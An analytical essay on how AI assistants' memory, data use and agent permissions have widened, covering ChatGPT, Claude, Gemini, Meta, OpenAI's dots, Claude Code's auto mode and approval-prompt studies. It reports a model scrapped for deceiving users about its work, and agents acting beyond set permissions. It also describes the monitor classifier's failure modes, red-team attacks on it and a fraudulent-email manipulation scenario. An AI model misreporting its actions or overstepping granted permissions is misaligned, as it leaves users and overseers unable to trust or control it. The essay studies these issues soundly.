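In 2024 OpenAI also said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details, such as health information, unless a user asked it to. That limit made more sense when memory was a list of saved details. A program that can look through the original chats can find a diagnosis there even if it was never saved separately, and OpenAI now tells users that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it.

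### What deletion removes

Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she is looking for a new job and later wants it to forget this. She has to delete the chat and, if ChatGPT saved the fact separately, the saved fact too, because deleting one leaves the other. If she uploaded her CV and linked a mailbox containing emails from recruiters, she also has to delete the file and disconnect the mailbox, then check ChatGPT's memory summary.

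The menu's "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. Turning memory off doesn't delete her chats, and if she turns it back on, ChatGPT may learn about the job search from them again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

According to the FTC, Amazon kept Alexa transcripts even after users deleted the audio. Deleting data from OpenAI's assistant can also leave related data behind, but OpenAI explains this on a public help page.

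Google gave Gemini a similar memory of past chats in August 2025, and it was on by default. Users can delete their chats, but according to Google's privacy notice for Gemini, this doesn't remove chats that human reviewers have already seen. Google separates those from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was more cautious at first. In August 2025 Claude could search old chats only when a user asked it to. Anthropic released a memory feature that works without being asked to work teams in September and to individual subscribers in October. Users had to turn it on in the settings. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic normally removes it from its systems within 30 days.

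All three companies also let users chat without creating memories. OpenAI calls these temporary chats, and in 2024 it promised that they would neither use memory nor contribute to training. They still don't contribute to training or create memories, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. But they can now use existing memories unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the chat begins. Some people will want a private chat that still takes account of details such as their vegetarian diet. Others learned the 2024 rule and may not look at the new option.

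### Training and advertising

OpenAI may use consumers' chats and memories to improve its models unless they turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". By default it doesn't train on the content of business accounts.

Until 2025, Anthropic generally did not train its models on consumers' chats. On 28 August that year, it announced that it would do so for users who allowed it, including those using its coding tool. It said the data would make Claude better at tasks such as coding and improve its detection of scams and abuse. For users who agreed, it also extended the time it keeps chats from 30 days to five years, explaining that models take years to develop. Users who refused kept the 30-day limit.

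To keep using Claude, existing users had to choose by 8 October whether to allow training on their data. The window that asked them had a large "Accept" button and a small training switch already set to "on", so anyone who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training. A high acceptance rate would therefore be weak evidence of what users wanted.

The feature hypothesis does not explain this change well. Claude still answers questions for people who refuse to let their chats be used for training, so the permission serves future models rather than the user's current conversation. Amazon made a similar case for keeping Alexa recordings. Anthropic did at least tie the longer retention period to the user's choice about training, so refusing training also limited how long the data was kept.

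On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to select the posts and ads they see. If someone chats about hiking, Meta may show her hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta said this would make recommendations more relevant. It began notifying users ten weeks in advance but gave them no setting to opt out. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

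Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. This limits ad targeting, but how much depends on how well software recognises those subjects. For example, an advertiser might guess that someone who asks for gluten-free recipes every week has a health condition, even if she never mentions her health.

Alexa users learned about ad targeting after Iqbal and colleagues had inferred it from outside the company. Meta told people in advance, which let them avoid the practice and gave critics plenty of time to object, but it went ahead anyway.

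### Who reads the conversations

The 2019 leaks were mostly about people who listened to improve a product. Chatbot companies also have people read conversations for safety. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained reviewers assess flagged accounts or chats, for example when a user may be planning violence. The reviewers have limited access to user information and work under confidentiality rules.

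There is a good argument for human review, since software may miss irony or fiction and a wrong guess could have serious consequences. But OpenAI's reviewers see far more than Alexa's did, who usually heard one short clip. OpenAI's reviewers may look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.

Google also has reviewers read some Gemini chats to improve its services, and in its privacy notice it advises people not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. For adults, the setting that saves chats and permits this review was on by default when the notice appeared. After 2019, Google had let reviewers hear recordings from its older Assistant only if users agreed, so access seems to be widening again, as the exposure hypothesis predicts.

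The match isn't perfect, because Google kept a separate setting for Gemini audio, which was off by default. Google may have kept its 2019 rule for voice recordings without ever considering it for text. A user who types her symptoms would have reason to find that distinction odd.

### Agents that sign in

Account access has changed faster than memory. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an experimental agent that used a web browser. OpenAI trained it to stop for the user at critical points, such as entering a password, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. Its successor, ChatGPT agent, launched that July and prompted users to log in themselves, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). It also asked for confirmation before high-impact actions and, on certain sites, required the user to supervise it in a "watch mode". OpenAI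 warned that these safeguards did not remove all the risk.

A year later, an agent no longer needed its user to start each task. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* gives the example of an agent updating a presentation when new feedback arrives by email. The user sets this up, but someone else's message then starts the work.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, which it calls "always-on agents built to handle everything" in *Introducing dots*. Each dot has its own computer and works between chats, using the apps its owner connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the owner decides what a dot may do on its own and can add custom rules, and OpenAI runs a separate check before the dot acts.

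A personal dot at first required ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. After testing dots with some ChatGPT Plus subscribers in November, OpenAI opened them to Plus, which costs $20 a month, on 2 December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Altman had told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the first release was small because dots need a lot of computing power and OpenAI wanted to learn how people would use them. OpenAI credited the wider release to better efficiency. How soon most people can have such an agent may therefore depend as much on computing costs as on safety.

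Dots can look for ways to help before anyone asks. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. Another notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only after she approves. In these examples, dots read and search unprompted but need approval before committing the owner to anything.

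The journalist Casey Newton's test involved other people more. His dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, answered his bookkeeper's questions and found a lease to help fill in an insurance form, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The work was useful and impressed Newton, but the bookkeeper and the radio producer had no say in whether a dot read their messages. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so a user will be able to copy one into a conversation, which may at least let the others see that a dot is present.

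Since December, a ChatGPT dot has also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Once the owner approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). If a site keeps people signed in for a month, one approval gives the dot access to the account for a month. OpenAI says its model never sees the password when the owner uses the password manager 1Password, but this doesn't protect what is in the account.

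Owners in the US can also let a dot buy things through ChatGPT's Wallet, approving each purchase. But if a shop already has the owner's card on file, a dot signed in to that shop may be able to buy without the Wallet. The owner's protection then depends on OpenAI's general rules about when a dot has to ask.

Meta's agent, Muse, is the main rival to dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes the wider release of dots as part of that competition. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) compares the two because both keep context and continue working over time. Muse is free, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said Meta will fund it by taking a cut of transactions.

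This gives Meta a reason to want Muse to buy things and to make purchases easy to approve. It doesn't show that Muse pushes people to shop, and a fee on purchases is easier to understand than advertising based on private chats. OpenAI has a different incentive, because a subscriber pays the same however much her dot works. But a dot is harder to give up when more accounts are connected to it, so both companies gain when users connect more accounts.

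Trust in an agent also depends on whether its reports are true. The day before the launch, OpenAI said it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. The trust hypothesis depends on users noticing mistakes, but a user who relies on her agent to tell her what it did will miss any mistakes it doesn't report.

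### Four permissions, granted one at a time

ChatGPT separates connecting an account from granting permission to use it. For workplaces, OpenAI offers permission levels that range from a prompt before every reading or change to automatic approval of low-risk actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* adds that a default can be set before the user has connected a particular app. A user might therefore relax the default when only a to-do list is connected, and later link a mailbox without considering that the same default applies. Todoist, a to-do list company, answers the question of how to turn off ChatGPT's prompt before every change, so some users evidently find it tiresome. Other companies keep a few prompts whatever the user has chosen. Claude for Chrome keeps them for downloads and sensitive data, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*.

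Nora, an invented user, leaves memory on in January, links her iCloud mail in March and her calendar in June, and adds a bank card in December. OpenAI's help pages and MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) describe the powers in the table. Her approval settings determine which of these powers require an approval prompt.

| Step | What it permits alone | What it adds to the earlier steps |
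|---|---|---|
| Memory | Using what Nora said in one chat to answer her, or to search the web, in another | |
| Email | Searching and reading her mail, managing drafts, sending messages | Putting something she said in a chat into a message to another person |
| Calendar | Reading, adding and changing events | Looking up what she and a colleague have written to each other, moving their meeting and telling him |
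| Payments | Making a purchase that she approves | Finding a reason to buy in her mail, a free date in her calendar and her preferences in memory |

Nora answers four questions, but the four permissions can combine in eleven ways (six pairs, four sets of three, and all four together). She may be right to grant all four permissions, since an assistant with only one couldn't book a dentist who has evening appointments, avoid her choir practice and pay the deposit.

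Suppose Nora gets a fake email that appears to come from her daughter's school, with a link to buy tickets for the school play. With only the email permission, her assistant might mention the play in a summary, and she might notice the odd address when she opened the message. With all four permissions, the assistant can check that she is free on Friday, recall that her daughter has a part and propose buying two tickets for $30. The approval prompt then shows a purchase Nora wants, on a night she can go and at a sensible price, but from a fraudulent seller.

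The prompt protects her well against a purchase she doesn't want, but much less well against this one, because the assistant has already done the checking that might have made her suspicious. OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. The fake email can work without a hidden instruction if it is believable.

Removing a permission also doesn't undo its past use. If Nora disconnects her mailbox, ChatGPT can't read new mail, but the conversations in which it already used her mail remain, and memory can draw on them. To fully reverse the permission, she would have to find and delete every chat since March that used her email.

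### How the changes compare with Alexa's

The table lists the main dated changes in these assistants in the same format as the Alexa ledger. It covers several companies and leaves out many smaller changes, so its totals can't be compared with Alexa's.

| Date | Change | Dimension | Direction | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | ChatGPT saves facts across chats | Retention | Wider | Opt-out |
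| February 2024 | Temporary chats use no memory | Use | Narrower | Opt-in |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT draws on all past chats | Use | Wider | Opt-out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent acts on websites | Action | Wider | Opt-in |
| August 2025 | Gemini draws on past chats | Use | Wider | Opt-out |
| August to October 2025 | Anthropic trains on consumer chats and keeps them for five years | Use | Wider | Required choice, preset to yes |
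| October 2025 | Claude's memory reaches individual subscribers | Use | Wider | Opt-in |
| 16 December 2025 | Meta uses AI chats to choose ads | Use | Wider | None |
| By late 2026 | ChatGPT's memory can draw on linked email | Use | Wider | Unclear |
| By late 2026 | Temporary chats can use memories | Use | Wider | Choice in each chat |
| 29 September 2026 | Dots work between chats | Action | Wider | Opt-in |
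| 2 December 2026 | Dots sign in with saved passwords | Action | Wider | Opt-in |

The changes to memory and data use look much like Alexa's. Most took effect for people who did nothing or clicked through, and the only narrowing in the table helps people who seek it out. The privacy of temporary chats then weakened a little. Requiring approval for Wallet purchases doesn't count as a narrowing, because it limits a power that OpenAI was introducing at the same time.

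The table's three expansions of what assistants can do were all opt-in, whereas Amazon moved Prime members to Alexa+ without asking them first. One likely reason is that OpenAI can change how it uses the chats it already stores by changing a setting or a policy, but it can't enter a mailbox or charge a card until somebody gives it access. The exception is at work. OpenAI turned dots on by default for companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, so an employee may get one because the IT department didn't turn it off.

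This protection may not last once people have connected their accounts. As with Hunches, a company can put an existing connection to a new use. After a user had given ChatGPT access to her email, OpenAI didn't need another password to make her mail a source for memory.

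## What usage data and experiments show about approving agents' actions

Once someone has connected an account, an approval prompt is often the last check on what an agent does with it, but the prompt protects people only if they read it. The best data on whether they do come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before most such actions unless the user had changed the settings. Anthropic collected most of these data and cited some of them when it changed that default, so it had an interest in the results.

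### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

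Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. This fits the trust hypothesis better than a rise in approvals alone would, because people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, and their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

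But interrupting an agent is different from refusing it a permission. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A programmer may notice that the agent is editing the wrong function but miss that it has opened a file of passwords. Someone who approves everything in advance also has no prompts to refuse, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals.

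Anthropic also compared different people. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted full automation from the start, while people who distrusted the agent may have quit long before their 750th session. To show that trust grows with experience, Anthropic would need to follow the same users over time.

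Interviews suggest that both trust and fatigue make people less careful with agents' permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of the 107 said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee trusted the tools more because they had matured. Another had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, "so after that, I stopped caring". A third interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of it.

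To the company, these people look the same because they all click "allow". Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. For example, a user who is offered a standing permission after ten approvals may have stopped reading the requests after the third.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they do read some of what it shows them. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does, and rejecting one may only mean asking for changes.

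Many users have turned off some or all of the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips all permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

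These standing permissions are often much wider than they look. Suppose a programmer, tired of approving the same Python test, permits every command that starts with "python". Python programs can also delete files, read saved passwords and send data over the internet, so the rule lets the agent do nearly anything.

Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half of them did, which is still roughly a quarter of all active users.

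### One dangerous command

To find out whether people catch a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

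Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment, having a person review the commands that the check missed would have added little. The testers refused only six of those 116 commands, so using both safeguards would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

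Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length. The testers' decline looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the people who saw the command after 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

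Habituation explains only part of the result, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may not have understood it, and others may have wanted to finish a paid task. They may also have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could hurt them. Programmers working on their own projects have more to lose and might approve such commands less often.

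Anthropic's earlier data suggest that people sometimes notice when an agent does something they hadn't authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised. Anthropic collected these actions partly from sessions in which an employee had refused them, so attentive people had caught at least some at the time. The check missed 17% of the 52, or about nine, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

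On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its good score doesn't come from blocking nearly everything.

### From approval prompts to an automated check

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits those inside the current project without asking. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews most of the riskier actions, such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A fast filter clears most actions, and the classifier examines the rest more carefully. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

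In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Sometimes the classifier treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action.

Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview to customers on its Team plan and warned that some risky actions might still get through, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. People who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on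 those plans, which extended it well beyond programming. Enterprise customers were to get an email before their default changed.

Under the rules of the Alexa ledger, this change counts as an opt-out expansion of what the agent may do without approval. A user who had been answering every prompt and did nothing in August now has an agent that runs commands without asking her. Anthropic also benefits. It says that employees who use auto mode at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, and that the mode makes its newest models more practical for jobs that run for hours.

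Anthropic argues that auto mode protects users better than prompts they don't read. For some users it also narrows what the agent may do, because it suspends the broadest standing permissions, including rules like the Python one, so that the classifier can examine those commands. Making auto mode the default can therefore tighten control for users who had permitted almost everything while loosening it for those who read each request. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for these careful readers.

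The testers' results give a rough idea of how much better the check might be. Out of 100 dangerous commands, about 86 would get past the testers and 11 past the check. If people respond to the new default by giving the agent more work, it would have to attempt about

86.4 ÷ 11.0 ≈ 7.9

times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through than under manual approval. Such a large increase seems unlikely for users who were clicking through prompts. For a user who catches as many dangerous commands as the check does, any increase would leave her worse off.

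Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. The company graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The sample also has the same problem as the leaked Google clips, because it contains only sessions that a system picked out. If that system flags auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, the share with serious harm will look lower in auto mode.

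Outside firms tested the check with deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, invented attacks to get past it, and Anthropic's improvements then reduced the share that the check missed from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in material it read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Nearly all of the protection in this test came from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the latest models ran without the check.

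Anthropic could get better evidence by randomly assigning some new users either prompts or auto mode as their default, then counting cases of serious unintended harm in all their sessions. The results would be more convincing if an outside group did the counting.

Anthropic announced the change a week ahead and published its reasons. But it asked only people who had already chosen a mode, and those who never chose one are the most likely to keep the new default.

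### Permissions that users can't see or take back

With an approval prompt, the user at least knows that a decision is being made. With automatic review, users have to rely on the settings to know what an agent may do, and the settings can be misleading. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, before the default changed. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control.

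In the Claude chatbot, the researchers set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That inference was reasonable, and an unsent draft does little harm, but a person who picks "Needs approval" will probably expect to be asked. The only way to be sure that Claude wouldn't use the tool without asking was to block it entirely.

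The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. It opened Gmail there without asking, although ordinary ChatGPT asked first. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but the old session still had it when reopened.

Michael and Roesner judged all five products from the outside, and companies update them often, so some of these faults may have been fixed. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and the commercial agents were generally better at this. None of the 21 had all three of low effort for the user, formally precise rules, and enforcement that always gives the same answer.

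### What people without a software background approve

Two experiments tested everyday permissions such as sharing an address or buying insurance. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share for various tasks. Participants could allow or refuse the sharing of each item, either once or always. Five of the 20 questions also included data that the task didn't need.

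When the assistant made such mistakes, the proportion of people who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%, and the proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79%. This only weakly supports the trust hypothesis, because participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" in five questions, and refusing to share unneeded data is sensible even if you trust the assistant completely.

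People had more difficulty when they couldn't tell that the assistant was wrong. They refused to share data 62.5% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary, but shared it 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary. An assistant that asks for a passport number to book a domestic flight may get it because the request looks like part of the booking.

Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicted people's decisions with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model could spare users many prompts. But it learns what people choose, and 97% of the participants shared more than was required on at least one task. Even a model that predicted a user's choices perfectly would repeat her oversharing without giving her another chance to notice it.

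*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of approving an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

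One group was asked to approve every action. Another was asked only about actions that an automated check had flagged. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Approval method | Participants | Average prompts | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
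| Prompt after an automated check | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least, because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the prompts came, people mostly said yes. Only the difference from the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

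It isn't clear why the rule-writers were more willing to approve. The most cautious people had chosen "never" for private information, so they didn't see those prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But this can't explain the lounge pass result. Nearly all the rule-writers got a prompt for it, and 61% approved, compared with 32% of people who were asked about each action separately. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

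An action can also go beyond the task without doing harm. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and all 31 rule-writers who were asked about it agreed to it. People's contradictions are a better sign of trouble. In 56 cases, rule-writers were asked to approve an action to which they had earlier answered "never", and in 24 of those they approved it. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a system protects people.

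The automated check flagged all seven excess actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. Yan's result shows that a good warning system can fail when a person makes the final decision. It doesn't test Claude Code's auto mode, in which Claude usually looks for another way to continue when the check blocks an action.

### From programmers to households

Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool. A household assistant that asks for approval three times a day would take more than two weeks to reach 50 prompts. People may well get used to those prompts too, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether requests spread over weeks reduce attention as much as requests made in a single afternoon.

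Household requests can also be easier to judge. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the excess ones, which the prompts described in plain language. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but most people can understand "buy a lounge pass" more quickly than a shell command. Plain wording does not help when the request itself looks right, as with Nora's tickets from a fraudulent seller.

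A household assistant's mistakes may be harder to undo than a coding agent's, because it sends messages, buys things and books appointments. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can often reverse a bad edit. Anthropic reported that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents its customers had built, but nearly half of those actions were in software engineering.

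Anthropic's reassuring finding that experienced users interrupt more is the least likely to apply to agents that work unattended. A programmer can interrupt Claude Code because she is at her desk watching it work, but an agent such as a dot is useful because it works while its owner is asleep or doing something else.

The October extension of auto mode therefore went further than the published evidence. Anthropic says its data are specific to Claude Code, although it says it used the findings to improve the check across its products. For code, the check has a fairly clear boundary, because by default it trusts only the project the user is working in. Whether an email is safe to forward depends on who receives it, so a mailbox has no such boundary. The 89% from the coding experiment is weak evidence of how well a check would work on email.

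In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of programmers said they would never let an agent have their email or other personal information. The survey asked about coding tools, which seldom need access to email, so the same programmers might grant it to a household assistant that needed it.

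## Where permissions narrowed, and where speakers and agents differ

Smart speakers are weak evidence for a forecast about agents because they are an obvious place to look for permission creep. Someone looking for a product whose permissions widened will probably find one, even if such products are unusual.

Suppose there are ten comparable technologies. If permissions usually narrow, so that each technology has only a 30% chance of widening, the chance that at least one of the ten widened is

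1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%.

If permissions usually widen, with a 70% chance for each technology, the chance that at least one of the ten widened is over 99.9%. Finding one example of widening therefore hardly helps to tell the two cases apart. A technology picked at random would be better evidence, because its permissions are more than twice as likely to have widened if widening is usual. The calculation treats the ten as independent, which is wrong where companies copy each other, but finding one example is still weak evidence.

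The history of Alexa is more useful for explaining how permissions widen than for estimating how often they do. To learn what might stop the widening, we need to look at products whose permissions narrowed, such as phone apps and Microsoft's Recall. These were also chosen for their trend, so they can't show how common narrowing is either.

### Phone apps had to start asking

Until 2015, installing an Android app meant accepting its whole list of permissions. Someone who didn't want a torch app to know her location had to go without the app. Few people used the list to decide whether to install an app. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to it during an installation.

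With Android 6.0 in 2015, Google made apps request sensitive permissions while the apps were in use. A map app, for example, would ask for the user's location when she opened the map. She could refuse and keep the app, or agree and withdraw the permission later. Developers could delay the change by building their apps for older versions of Android until 2018, when Google's app store stopped accepting new apps and updates built that way.

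Android 11 added one-time permissions for location, the camera and the microphone in 2020. It also began removing permissions from apps that the owner had not opened for months, and Google extended this to older versions of Android from December 2021. Automatic removal helps people who never open their settings. The only narrowing of that kind in the Alexa ledger is the deletion of unused child profiles, which a regulator imposed.

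*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) measured how people responded to the new requests. Over six weeks, its 157 participants accepted 84% of requests. They refused 23% of microphone requests and 10% of calendar requests. Under the old system, anyone who wanted the app would have had to grant all of these permissions. Participants were also uncomfortable with about a tenth of the permissions they granted, so the prompts didn't remove reluctant consent.

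Google also warned developers when their app requested a permission that few similar apps needed. According to *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti and colleagues, 2019), 59% of the apps that received a warning dropped permissions. Some might have dropped them anyway, but warning developers spares users a decision, which matters if they get tired of prompts.

Some permissions did not become harder to get. Android 6.0 grants apps internet access without a prompt, even though they need it to send anyone's data off the device.

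Apple made its main change in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app loses access to an advertising identifier that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. Apple's rule did block the identifier, but the apps contained about as many tracking components as before. Some companies also broke the rules by working out a substitute identifier from the phone's characteristics.

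A smaller test in *The AppChk Crowd-Sourcing Platform* (2021) compared seven apps on successive versions of Apple's software and found no clear fall in tracking. The paper came out the month the consent rule took effect, so it offers little evidence about the rule itself. Meta's revenue forecast suggests that the rule did have an effect. The company told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had a reason to stress the damage because it was campaigning against the rule, but companies seldom exaggerate bad news to their shareholders.

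### Recall retreated before its release

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that frequently takes screenshots and makes them searchable. Microsoft intended it for Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI, and planned to turn it on by default. According to Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Recall stores and analyses the screenshots on the computer and doesn't send them to Microsoft.

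Storing the pictures locally did not keep them safe from other people. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that the early version left sensitive information such as passwords in unsecured text files. In June, SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default* reported that security researchers had documented several ways for malware to steal the data.

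That month, Microsoft made Recall opt-in, added encryption and required users to confirm their identity before searching their history. It also cancelled the general release planned for 18 June and said that volunteers would test the feature first. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft later promised to let owners remove Recall completely. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced the general release on 25 April 2025, with Recall still opt-in.

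Microsoft's change did narrow what would have happened to people who did nothing. But it came before ordinary customers had the feature, so Microsoft gave up no data it was already using and disrupted nobody's habits. A company would give up more by reversing an established default, such as Amazon's storage of Alexa recordings.

The security dispute continued in April 2026, when the Swiss security specialist Alexander Hagenah released a tool that copies Recall's pictures without needing administrator rights, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026). The tool waits until the user has logged in and takes the pictures after Recall has decrypted them, so it doesn't have to break the encryption. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* quotes Microsoft's reply that such access is "consistent with intended protections and existing controls".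 Microsoft has a point, because malware running in a user's account can read many other things too, but Recall puts months of the user's activity in one place.

In April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall. Windows Central's *You won* had reported in January, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered the feature a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea.

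Microsoft has since been testing a possible successor to Recall, which was called Context Vault in October. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes it as a separate app that takes no automatic pictures and has users add content themselves. Frischholz's *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?* reports that the test version uses AI models in the cloud and has an interface that lets assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT read the collection. Recall did neither. If Microsoft releases the app in this form, it will collect considerably less than Recall but let more companies see what it collects. Microsoft hasn't announced the app, so these details may change.

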